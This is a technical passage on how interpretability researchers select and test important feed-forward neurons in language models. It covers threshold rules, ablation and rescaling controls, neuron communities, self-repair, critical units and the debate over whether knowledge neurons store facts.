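Suppose a token has a logit of 20 and a method gives ten neurons the scores 4.0, 3.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.8 and −2.2, measured in logits. The positive scores add up to 11.0.

| Rule | Cut-off | Scores that pass | Key neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three highest scores | none | 4.0, 3.0, 1.5 | 3 |
| At least 20% of the maximum | 0.8 | 4.0, 3.0, 1.5, 0.9 | 4 |
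| Fewest neurons that reach 90% of the positive total | sum of 9.9 | 4.0, 3.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0.7 | 5 |
| At least 0.5% of the logit | 0.1 | all eight positive scores | 8 |
| Three largest scores, ignoring the sign | none | 4.0, 3.0, −2.2 | 3 |

The first and last rules both return three neurons, but the last replaces a neuron that raised the logit by 1.5 with one that lowered it by 2.2. Researchers don't always say which of these two rules they used. Arora and colleagues describe taking the neurons with the highest scores, but their list of top neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" includes one with a score of −0.138, so they seem to have ranked that list by absolute value.

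### What each rule assumes

**Selecting a fixed number** of neurons makes methods easy to compare, because every method's set is the same size. Yu and Ananiadou did this when they disabled ten neurons for each of their eight scores. This approach means assuming that roughly the same number of neurons matter on every prompt, and selecting that many even when none matters.

A percentile threshold selects a fixed number of neurons in any one model, but that number grows with the size of the model. Tang and colleagues' 1% rule selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B and would select about 3,500 in Llama-7B. There is no obvious reason a larger model should need proportionally more neurons to choose between "is" and "are".

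**A share of the maximum** adapts to each prompt, but it depends heavily on the top-scoring neuron. If the top score in the example were 8.0 instead of 4.0, the cut-off would rise to 1.6 and only two neurons would pass. The neurons with scores of 1.5 and 0.9 would drop out even though their contributions hadn't changed.

**A share of the positive total** is a meaningful threshold only if it makes sense to add the scores, and it can select a huge number of neurons when many have small scores. In Yu and Ananiadou's data on capital cities, the top 100 neurons in Llama-7B accounted for only about 8% of the positive total, and reaching 90% would have taken more than a thousand.

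**A fraction of the output measure** suits scores such as RelP, which divide the measure among the model's components. For their question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept neurons with a score of at least 0.005 of the measure, which was the sum of the five highest logits. If those logits were about 20 each, the cut-off would be 0.5, five times the value in the table. (The neurons' scores would change as well, since they would count effects on all five logits.)

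Another problem with this rule is that a logit has no natural zero. If some other component raised every logit by 20, the probabilities would stay the same, but the token's logit would go from 20 to 40. The cut-off in the example would then double to 0.2, and the neuron with a score of 0.1 would no longer pass.

**A null distribution** shows how high scores get by chance. To build one, we break the link between the neurons and what we want to explain, then compute the scores as usual. For a correlation score, we can shuffle the labels of the prompts. For a score on one token, we can use randomly chosen target tokens instead. We might then set the cut-off so that the highest score exceeds it in only 5% of shuffled runs. With only eight prompts, as in the earlier example, no cut-off helps, because too many neurons get a perfect score by chance.

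A null that is too easy to beat makes any selection look good, so the details of the shuffling matter. Shilov and colleagues used a fairly strict shuffle to check groups of neurons that often score highly together. They swapped neurons between groups within each layer, preserving each group's size and the number of groups each neuron belonged to. In a comparison on one million prompts, the real groups passed the tests on 9.94% of the evaluation prompts and the shuffled groups on 2.91%. Nearly a third of the apparent success could therefore come from properties the shuffle preserves, such as the influence of individual neurons.

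### Comparing scores across layers, positions and prompts

To rank all neurons in one list, we have to assume that a score of 2 means the same thing everywhere in the model. This holds for the direct contribution score on a single prompt, because every neuron adds to the same final logit, but not for probability increase, which favours the last layers, or for estimates of total effects, which can count the same logits twice.

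The same issue arises across token positions. For the "secretaries" sentences, the highest scores that Arora and colleagues list are 0.516 at "cars", where the model predicts the verb, 0.151 at "secretaries" and 0.056 at "near". If we kept only neurons scoring at least a fifth of the overall maximum, we would have about twenty at "cars", two at "secretaries" and none at "near". We would learn little from that set about how the model detects that the subject is plural.

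One solution is to select a fixed number of neurons in each layer. Shilov and colleagues took the top five per layer from layers 0 to 29, for a total of 150 per prompt. They left out the last two layers because the scores there seemed less concentrated in a few neurons. Their method doesn't require scores to be comparable across layers, but it treats all layers as equally important, so it selects the fifth-ranked neuron in a layer that hardly affects the output and omits the sixth-ranked neuron in a crucial layer.

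Raw direct contributions and log-probability increases from different prompts can also be on different scales. We can divide each prompt's scores by their maximum or their total, or use only the ranks. Dividing by the total is risky when some scores are negative. The ten scores in the example add up to 8.0, so the top neuron's share is 50%. If the lowest score were −9.2 instead of −2.2, the total would be 1.0 and the top neuron's share would be 400%.

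### Averaging and intersection

Even when scores are comparable across prompts, the way we combine them can change which neuron ranks first. The table gives the scores of three invented neurons on four prompts. In the last column, a neuron passes on a prompt if its score is at least 20% of the highest score on that prompt.

| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Mean size | Prompts passed |
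|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Occasional | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Mixed | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3.0 | 2 |

The occasional neuron has the highest mean score, the mixed neuron has the highest mean absolute score, and the steady neuron passes the threshold on the most prompts. The mean, which Arora and colleagues used for the agreement task, is suited to measuring total influence over a dataset. Counting prompts is suited to finding neurons that do the same thing every time. The mean absolute score doesn't show whether a neuron helped or hindered the answer.

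Dai and colleagues counted prompts to find their "knowledge neurons". They reasoned that different phrasings of a fact should share the neurons that express it but not the neurons that respond to grammar or particular words. They therefore used only relations with at least four phrasings, and selected neurons as follows:

1. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons with a score above 20% of the maximum.
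2. They then kept only neurons that passed on more than 70% of the phrasings. With nine phrasings, that means at least seven.
3. For each relation, such as "capital of", they moved the 70% up or down in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

Because of the last step, their average of 4.13 neurons per fact reflects the range they chose in advance, not how many neurons a fact needs. If they had aimed for ten, they would have found about ten. The required share of phrasings also varies between relations, so a neuron that counts as a knowledge neuron for one relation might have failed the standard for another.

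The intersection removes only neurons that are specific to a phrasing. A neuron that promotes city names in general would pass on every phrasing of "The capital of Ireland is". In the paper's baseline, which selected neurons by activation alone and then applied the same three steps, two facts with different relations still shared nearly half their neurons on average. To remove such neurons, we have to compare different facts.

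### Neurons that score highly on most prompts

Shilov and colleagues set aside "always on" neurons, each of which ranked in the top five of its layer on more than 20% of prompts. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so a random ranking would put a given neuron in the top five on only 0.035% of prompts.

The researchers still left the "always on" neurons running when they tested whether a small group of neurons was enough to preserve a prediction. They switched off the rest of the feed-forward neurons in the same layers. In one test, they kept six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an", and four "always on" neurons. The six neurons are the part of the explanation specific to "an", but the result doesn't show that they could preserve the prediction without the other four.

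Two unrelated neurons that often score highly will often do so on the same prompts, even if neither is on the "always on" list. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this with a z-score, which measures how far the number of shared prompts exceeds the number expected from each neuron's own frequency.

If two neurons each rank highly on 10% of 10,000 prompts, they would share about 100 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10. Sharing 180 therefore gives a z-score of about 8. Two neurons that each rank highly on 1% of the prompts would share about one by chance, so they need to share only nine for the same z-score. The researchers kept pairs that had a z-score of at least 8 and shared at least five prompts.

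### Query-relevant neurons and long answers

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, combine several of these steps. They wanted to find the neurons behind answers longer than one token, which most scoring methods can't handle directly, so they turned each question into a multiple-choice question. They added wrong answers from the same subject or language and told the model to reply with only the letter of the correct option. The target is then a single token, such as "B", however long the answer is.

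They used three prompt templates per question and shuffled the options. They scored the neurons of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B using integrated gradients with 16 steps. In this model's gated layers, they varied only the factor without the Swish function. This gives the same score as varying the whole activation, because scaling one factor while holding the other fixed scales the product by the same amount. They summed each neuron's scores over the three templates and divided the sum by the total for all neurons.

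To find neurons that are specific to a question, they gave less weight to those that score highly on many questions. If there are $N$ questions and neuron $i$ scores above 20% of the maximum on $n_i$ of them, its weight is

$$\log \frac{N}{n_i + 1}$$

The final score is the neuron's score on the question times this weight. Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to common words. The table shows the calculation for the top three neurons from the first example, with 100 questions and invented counts.

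| Score | Questions where it passes the cut-off | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 49 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| 3.0 | 9 | 2.30 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.91 | 5.9 |

The neuron with the highest score drops to third place. Chen and colleagues would remove it altogether, because they exclude "common neurons" that pass the threshold on more than 30% of the questions. They took the 20 neurons with the highest weighted scores and removed the common ones, which left an average of 12 to 17, depending on the subject or language.

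The top tokens of the common neurons included punctuation marks, the names of months, and the letters "B" and "C". The letter neurons are a by-product of the multiple-choice format. They affect the token the researchers scored, but they would have little effect on an answer written out in full.

Whether a neuron counts as common depends on the mix of questions. If one question in six is in French, a neuron that responds only to French can't pass the threshold on more than 30% of all questions. If half are in French, the same neuron could be removed as common.

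#### How much the weighting and removal helped

Chen and colleagues tested the neurons by setting them to zero. They then divided the average change in the correct answer's probability on the related questions by the average change on unrelated ones. A ratio of 1 means the neurons weren't specific to the related questions. The table gives the ratios for Llama-2-7B.

| Selection method | School subjects | Languages |
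|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients, following Dai and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Their method without the weighting | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Their method with common neurons included | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Their full method | 5.6 | 36.0 |

The rule for combining scores made far more difference here than the change of scoring method. But the rule has an advantage in this test, because it removes neurons that score highly on many questions, which are the ones most likely to affect unrelated questions. A ratio can also be very large just because the denominator is small, as when a change of 3.6% on related questions and 0.1% on unrelated ones gives a ratio of 36.

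In a second test, which did not involve unrelated questions, Chen and colleagues counted how often they could change an answer from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. On the language questions, setting the selected neurons to zero did this 24.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the version of Dai and colleagues' method. This improvement is much smaller than the gap between the ratios of 36.0 and 1.8. On the school subjects the improvement was larger, from 3.8% to 18.2%.

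### Neurons that hinder the answer

Most of these rules discard neurons with negative scores. In the first example, this leaves out the neuron with a score of −2.2, which had the third-largest effect on the logit. The neurons with positive scores help to explain why the model chose the token, but discarding the others loses information about why it wasn't more confident.

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) selects both good and bad neurons with a method called NeuronLLM. Like Chen and colleagues, it uses multiple-choice questions and integrated gradients, but it measures the probability of the correct letter among the four options instead of among the whole vocabulary. A neuron that raises all four letters equally therefore scores zero.

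In a test on 300 questions about the names of people, places and organisations, suppressing neurons selected with an adapted version of Chen and colleagues' method lowered the probability of all four answer letters on 272 questions. Many of those neurons must have made the model more likely to answer with a letter, whichever letter it was. The original method combines scores differently, so it might have filtered out some of them.

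#### Correcting for lucky answers

A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a neuron can get credit for a correct guess. Li and colleagues therefore present each question in three versions, with the options in a different order, and add up each neuron's scores across the three versions.

Suppose all four options are equally likely and a neuron slightly raises the logit of "A" regardless of the question. When "A" is correct, the neuron raises the probability of the correct answer by, say, 3 units. When another letter is correct, the neuron lowers that letter's probability by 1 unit. If "A" is correct in one of the three versions, the neuron's total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A neuron that responds to the content of the correct answer, and raises that answer's probability by 3 units in every version, has a total of 9. Shuffling therefore reduces the credit a neuron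 gets for favouring a letter but doesn't remove it. Removing it completely would take four versions, with the correct answer at each letter once.

When measuring performance, they also limit the effect of lucky guesses by counting a question as understood only if the model answers at least two of its three versions correctly. A model that guessed independently each time would still pass about 16% of the questions.

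#### Combining the scores for a task

To find the neurons for a whole task, Li and colleagues use five example questions. For each question, they list the 5,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 5,000 with the lowest. They discard a neuron as ambiguous if it is among the highest on one question and the lowest on another, so they would probably remove the "mixed" neuron from the earlier table. For each remaining neuron, they add up its scores on the questions where it appears in either list, then keep the 100 neurons with the highest totals and the 100 with the lowest.

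They tested the result on four tasks, including sentiment classification and commonsense reasoning. To make Llama 2 7B worse at a task, they set the activations of helping neurons to zero and doubled those of hindering neurons, changing 100 neurons in total. The table gives the average relative changes in accuracy.

| Neurons changed | Fall when trying to lower accuracy | Rise when trying to raise accuracy |
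|---|---|---|
| Helping neurons only | 42.1% | 14.3% |
| Hindering neurons only | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| Both kinds | 51.4% | 16.7% |

The second row is good evidence that neurons with negative scores matter, because changing only those neurons did about as much damage as changing only the helping neurons.

The last row is weaker evidence that the two kinds of neurons work best together, because Li and colleagues tried 11 mixtures, from all helping to all hindering neurons, and reported the best result. These mixtures include the first two rows, so the best mixture could not have done worse than either. On the sentiment task, it lowered accuracy exactly as much as the hindering neurons alone.

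#### The same neurons in several tasks

Many of the selected neurons appeared in more than one task. When Li and colleagues changed 100 of these common neurons in Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell by 38.5% on average, about three quarters of the effect of changing the neurons selected for each task. In Baichuan 2-7B, another open model, the two effects were almost equal, at 53.0% and 54.2%. Removing common neurons from the list therefore makes it more specific to the task, but can remove most of the neurons that the answer depends on. A researcher who wants to know why the model produced a token should report the common neurons separately instead of deleting them.

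Some neurons that help with one task hinder another. In one experiment, changing the neurons selected for sentiment raised accuracy on sentiment questions by 10.7% but lowered it on commonsense questions by 11.8%. If we averaged scores over both tasks, such neurons might score near zero and be left off the list.

### Choosing a threshold by its effect

Because the rules give such different answers, it is better to try many thresholds and measure the effect of each. Li and colleagues did this on the commonsense task with Llama 2 7B. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy for sets of different sizes.

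| Neurons changed | NeuronLLM | Adapted version of Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| 25 | 32.2% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 42.6% | accuracy rose |
| 100 | 50.3% | accuracy rose |
| 150 | 52.1% | accuracy rose |
| 200 | 52.7% | 13.0% |
| 250 | 52.1% | 17.8% |
| 500 | 52.7% | 29.6% |

Someone who tested only 100 neurons from the second method would conclude that they don't support the answer, but testing 500 would show a substantial effect.

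The first method's effect seems to level off at about 100 neurons, but this doesn't prove that the other neurons are unimportant. The model originally answered 56% of these questions correctly, so a relative fall of 52.7% leaves it at about 26%, which is close to guessing and leaves little room for accuracy to fall further. The correct answer's log probability would have been a more informative measure, because it can keep falling.

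We also need separate prompts for choosing the threshold and for reporting the result, since the best of many thresholds will look good partly by luck. Shilov and colleagues checked for this when they chose settings for dividing neurons into groups. They first searched all 16,384 combinations of 14 settings on the same prompts they used to measure the result. When they repeated the search on the training prompts alone, the same six settings were best, so the choice here didn't depend on which prompts they used. Those six covered 10.21% of the training prompts and 10.28% of the others.

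A reasonable procedure for a new question would be the following.

1. Divide the prompts into three parts, with different facts or sentences in each, not just different phrasings.
2. Score the neurons on the first part, combine the scores, and make separate rankings of helping and hindering neurons. Mark the neurons that also rank highly on unrelated prompts.
3. On the second part, intervene on sets of increasing size, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 neurons, and plot the effect against the size of the set. Add a curve for other neurons from the same layers with similar activations.
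4. Choose the smallest set that reaches a target set in advance, such as 90% of the effect of the largest set, after checking that the measure hasn't reached its floor.
5. Apply the same rule to the third part without changing it, and publish the whole curve alongside the number of key neurons.

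## Testing whether the selected neurons matter

If the selected neurons helped the model produce "Paris", then changing them should affect the probability of "Paris" more than changing comparable neurons does. Researchers test this by intervening on the neurons and running the model again. The results can mislead. Changing a neuron that contributed to the output may have little effect because other neurons can replace it. A large effect may also come from a neuron that the model needs for almost everything it does, which explains little about "Paris" in particular.

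### Removing, keeping, rescaling and editing

Removing the selected neurons tests their **necessity**. If we zero them and the model still gives "Paris" the same probability, they weren't necessary for that answer. Keeping them and removing the other neurons tests their **sufficiency**. Faithfulness and completeness apply these two tests to a whole dataset. Both tests become easier to pass as the set grows, and the set of all neurons passes trivially, so a result is hard to interpret without the size of the set.

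Rescaling multiplies the activations by a factor such as 0.5 or 2. If the neurons promote "Paris", smaller activations should make it less likely and larger ones more likely. If both changes make the output worse, the model probably depends on these activations being their usual size, which doesn't mean the neurons promote the answer.

Editing changes the neurons' output vectors, usually to make the model give a new answer. It is the least direct of the four tests, for reasons explained at the end of this section.

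All four need a comparison with other neurons. Random neurons are a weak control, since most are nearly inactive on any given prompt. A better control replaces each selected neuron with one from the same layer whose contribution has a similar length, $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert$, on the same prompts. Suppose removing ten selected neurons lowers the log probability of "Paris" by 2.0. If removing each of 100 matched sets lowers it by only 0.1 to 0.6, the choice of neurons clearly matters. If the matched sets lower it by 1.0 to 2.5, the selected neurons' effect is typical of neurons with contributions of that length.

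The other comparison is with unrelated prompts. Removing the neurons for "Paris" should have little effect on a sentence about cooking.

### Neuron communities in ten million prompts

Shilov and colleagues first looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that often score highly together, which they call neuron communities, and then examined what each group does. Most researchers instead choose a behaviour and then look for its neurons.

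1. They ran the model on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. They also added about half a million prompts on topics such as code and quiz questions. On each prompt, they scored neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient and kept the top five in each layer.
2. They built a graph that links the pairs of neurons with high z-scores, as described in the previous section.
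3. They divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm, which finds groups with many strong links inside them. A resolution setting controls how finely it divides the graph. They used six settings and pooled the results.
4. They removed the "always on" neurons and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.
5. They tested the communities on another ten million prompts.

For each test, they picked some of the layers that contain the community's neurons and set activations to zero there, at the last position only. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token distribution $p$ and the new one $q$:

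$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_w p_w \log \frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. With natural logarithms, if the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means it fell to 50%.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
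| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |

A community has to pass all three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. The layer test rules out layers that don't affect the output on that prompt. If we can remove a whole layer without changing the output, keeping any six of its neurons will seem to be enough, so the sufficiency test is meaningless there.

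#### How many prompts the communities explain

At least one community passed the test on 10.3% of the new prompts. The share was 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required a single community to pass in at least four layers together, and 3.3% for twelve layers. When they limited communities to 16 neurons, the share was still 6.7%.

These figures are easy to overstate. A prompt counts as explained if a community accounts for what the feed-forward neurons in one layer contribute, while the attention layers and all the other feed-forward layers keep working. With thousands of communities and many combinations of layers, some will also pass by luck. The shuffled communities described in the previous section passed on about 3% of prompts, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens.

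The other 90% of prompts don't necessarily depend on large numbers of neurons. On some, the tested layers may not matter enough to pass the layer test. The algorithm also puts each neuron in only one community at a given resolution, so it can split up neurons that work together. And the method misses neurons that matter only at earlier positions.

The table gives some of the communities, with one prompt for each.

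| What the community does | Neurons | End of the prompt | Top prediction before | Top prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes words that start with a vowel after "an" | 6 | "services play an" | essential (75%) | crucial (33%) |
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Copies a name from earlier in the text | 7 | A sentence about the file Delta.exe | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |
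| Multiplies and divides | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (100%) | 43 (51%) |
| Holds back the word "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

In each case, the model still produces a recognisable word or number after the removal. This is good evidence that the neurons have a specific function, since general damage would more likely produce nonsense.

Shilov and colleagues also had a language model classify 5,281 communities by function. Common phrases, such as "each other", made up 42.3% of the communities. Grammar made up only 2.9% but covered 15.3% of the explained prompts, because grammatical choices come up often. Retrieval and computation, which includes factual recall and arithmetic, covered 2.9% of those prompts. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate.

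### Six neurons for "an" before a vowel

The "an" community has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. To test how generally it works, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an", without first checking whether the community passed on them. The model's top token had an average probability of 0.57 on these prompts.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
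|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

So six of the 86,016 neurons, with help from the four "always on" neurons, account for nearly all of these layers' contribution to the prediction. Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. This control has the usual weakness, but the full set of test prompts gives better evidence that the community is specific to "an". The full community passed for 20,339 of those prompts, and 99.7% of the prompts it passed for ended in "an".

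Removing the six neurons alone did more damage than removing them along with almost everything else in their layers. Perhaps some of the remaining neurons make words that fit the meaning but start with a consonant, such as "crucial", more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. Removing the six made hardly any difference on some prompts, including set expressions such as "to give you an example", where the phrase probably determines the next word.

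#### Removing one neuron at a time

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community passed. They removed all the other neurons in the six layers except the "always on" ones, then tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing each of the six neurons.

| Members of the community kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
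| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

(The 4.56 isn't directly comparable with the 4.99 above, which is a median over different prompts with the rest of the six layers still working.)

The layer-14 neuron produces most of the effect when the other five are removed, but removing it alone changes nothing. Someone who ablated the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which each neuron adds some support for vowel words and several different combinations are enough to produce the effect.

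In the community that copies names, by contrast, removing a single layer-23 neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. We therefore need to test each group for redundancy. Testing every subset is practical for six neurons but not for 20, which have over a million subsets. For larger groups, one can remove random subsets of increasing size and see at what size the output starts to change.

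### When later layers make up for the loss

Removing a neuron may have no effect because of redundancy, meaning that the remaining neurons already provide enough support without changing their behaviour. The other reason is **self-repair**, in which later parts of the model change their behaviour in response to the removal. The results for the "an" neurons fit both explanations. When the layer-5 neuron is removed, the layer-14 neuron might be enough by itself, or it might become more active. Recording the layer-14 neuron's activation before and after the removal would show which happens.

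In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report clear cases of self-repair. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own direct contribution to the answer. Feed-forward layers near the end of the model also tended to lower the leading token's logit, but by less when an earlier part of the model had promoted that token less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout can't explain why it learned to compensate.

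In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models and measured the effects on ordinary text. The models usually compensated only partly for the removal, and the amount varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes a model overcompensated, so removing a head that supported a token made that token more likely.

They traced part of the repair to the final normalisation. Suppose the contributions to a token's logit add up to 12 before we divide by a scale of 6, which gives a logit of 2. If we remove a component that contributed 3, we expect a logit of 9/6, or 1.5. But the removal also shortens the residual vector. If the scale falls to 5 as a result, the logit is 9/5, or 1.8, and we measure a drop of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The rest of the repair involved small numbers of neurons that normally suppress the token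 and suppressed it less after the removal.

Both studies removed attention components, so the amount of repair may differ for feed-forward neurons. We can check by comparing a neuron's direct effect with its total effect. A large direct effect and a small total effect would mean that the neuron contributed, even though the model can compensate for its removal.

### Neurons whose removal harms everything

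A necessity test can also be too easy to pass. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a model useless. They added random noise to an input text 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the units in that order until the text's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, had risen at least tenfold. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

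In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 3 and 45 units were enough. Zeroing seven units in Llama-3.3-70B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.4 to 3,900,000, and the model answered simple questions with strings of backslashes.

In one example, Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 "What is the capital of France?" When they zeroed one of the three critical neurons, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74%. The probability fell to 46% with two zeroed and to 0.0005% with all three. Testing only this question would not show whether the neurons are specific to the capital of France.

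These units also interact far more strongly than the "an" neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity started at 17.9. Zeroing any one of four critical units raised it to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. The joint effect on log perplexity was more than 100 times the sum of the four separate effects.

How this result applies to feed-forward neurons as defined here is less clear. Most of the critical units belong to the layer's output matrix and seem to be coordinates of the layer's output, rather than the activations that the matrix multiplies. Each gated activation is the product of one output from each of the two input matrices, so zeroing either output removes the activation. Qin and colleagues also zeroed outputs of the input matrices and found no comparable collapse. Zeroing 1,000 random outputs of the ungated input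 matrix in a small Qwen model raised perplexity only from 18 to 21. Their test of the most important units is harder to use, because the paper gives identical figures for ranked and random masking in the gate matrix.

#### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected units by high activation instead of sensitivity to noise. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task. They kept the units that were among the most active in their part of the model on all four prompts, then zeroed a growing share of them until the model failed. They call the resulting units keystone neurons. Their definition of a neuron is broader than the one used here because it includes rows and columns of the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward matrices.

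In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of about 1.2 million units reduced the scores on all four kinds of task to zero. Several controls had much smaller effects:

- Zeroing 90 random units barely changed the scores. It took about 144,000 random units to reduce all four to zero.
- Zeroing the units with the largest weights lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 71% to 68%, and on mathematics from 50% to 30%.
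- Zeroing random units from one kind of matrix at a time changed little.

Ji and colleagues also replaced the activations with their averages over a response, and the scores still fell to zero, so the units do more than supply a constant that the rest of the model depends on.

None of these controls matches the keystone units in activation, the property the researchers used to select those units. A fairer comparison would use units that are just as active on one of the four prompts but not on the others. The scores also exaggerate the damage in some models. Guessing on a four-option test would give about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving answers in the required form. In Qwen3-8B, all four scores fell to zero even though the perplexity of web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

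### Checking that the effect is specific

We need to remove each set of neurons and test the model on several kinds of prompt to distinguish neurons specific to "Paris" from those the model needs for every prediction. The table gives invented changes in log probability.

| Neurons removed | "Paris" after a prompt about France | "Rome" after a prompt about Italy | Next token in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
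| Selected for "Paris" | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| Selected for "Rome" | −0.3 | −1.8 | −0.01 |
| Neurons for capitals in general | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.01 |
| Critical neurons | −12.0 | −11.5 | −10.0 |

The other columns show that the critical neurons aren't specific to "Paris", although they would look like the best explanation of it by the necessity test alone. The neurons for capitals in general help to explain why the answer is a capital city, but not why it is "Paris" rather than "Rome". We would miss this if we used only other capitals or only ordinary text as unrelated prompts.

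In the first two rows, each set serves as the control for the other. The second row rules out the possibility that the "Paris" set has little effect on "Rome" only because the model is very confident about Italy.

Researchers can also test neurons by rescaling them. Qin and colleagues multiplied the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B by different factors. Halving them raised the perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but multiplying them by 0.3 raised it to 2,194. Multiplying them by −5 raised it to only 189, while setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. The size of these activations therefore seems to matter more than their sign. If the units worked by promoting particular tokens, reversing them should have been worse than removing them. Ji and colleagues found that scaling keystone units up or down by a moderate amount sharply lowered a model's overall score, while random units could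 be scaled over a much wider range without such a drop.

### Whether knowledge neurons store knowledge

Dai and colleagues interpreted their "knowledge neurons" as the place where the model stores a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, agree that such neurons influence the answer but reject this interpretation.

The same method also found small groups of neurons for grammar. The test hid the determiner in sentences where the noun decides between forms such as "this" and "these", then looked for neurons behind the model's choice. Suppressing or strengthening these neurons shifted the probabilities of singular and plural determiners. If the method finds the same kind of neurons for a grammatical rule as for facts about the world, finding them can't by itself show that the model stores facts there.

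The effects were also mostly too small to change which answer was most likely, for both facts and grammar. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' results, because an answer that loses 29% of its probability may still be the most likely one.

Niu and colleagues then examined ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues (2022) that changes the output matrix of one feed-forward layer to replace a fact. They argued that a model that had really learned a new fact should also answer questions that reverse it or use synonyms. For example, if we edit the model's answer for a country's capital, the model should also name that country when asked about the new capital. ROME usually changed the answer to the edited question but often failed these tests.

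They conclude that the feed-forward weights contain patterns that link certain kinds of text to certain tokens, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. The grammar experiment is their strongest argument. The test with reversed questions depends more on how we define knowledge, since a model could store a fact in a form that works in only one direction.

The criticism does not refute the causal finding that the neurons raise the probability of the answer. That effect is enough to include them in an explanation of why the model produced a particular token. Showing that the model also looks up the fact in those neurons would require evidence about how it uses the fact elsewhere. In the survey by Shilov and colleagues, phrases, formatting and other patterns tied to particular tokens were far more common than factual recall. This fits the view of Niu and colleagues, although a method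 limited to the last position would miss facts that the model retrieves at the subject's name.

### Why a successful edit need not confirm a location

Editing seems to offer a stronger test, though changing a few neurons so that the model gives a different capital may not prove that those neurons held the old one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using causal tracing, the method behind ROME's choice of layer. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's vectors, restores the original values in one part of the model, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

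Hase and colleagues edited the same facts in different layers of GPT-J and found almost no relationship between the success of an edit and the size of the effect measured by tracing in that layer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest effects, but they often worked well in layers with small ones. The choice of layer affected how well an edit worked, but adding the tracing results for a particular fact barely improved the prediction of the edit's success.

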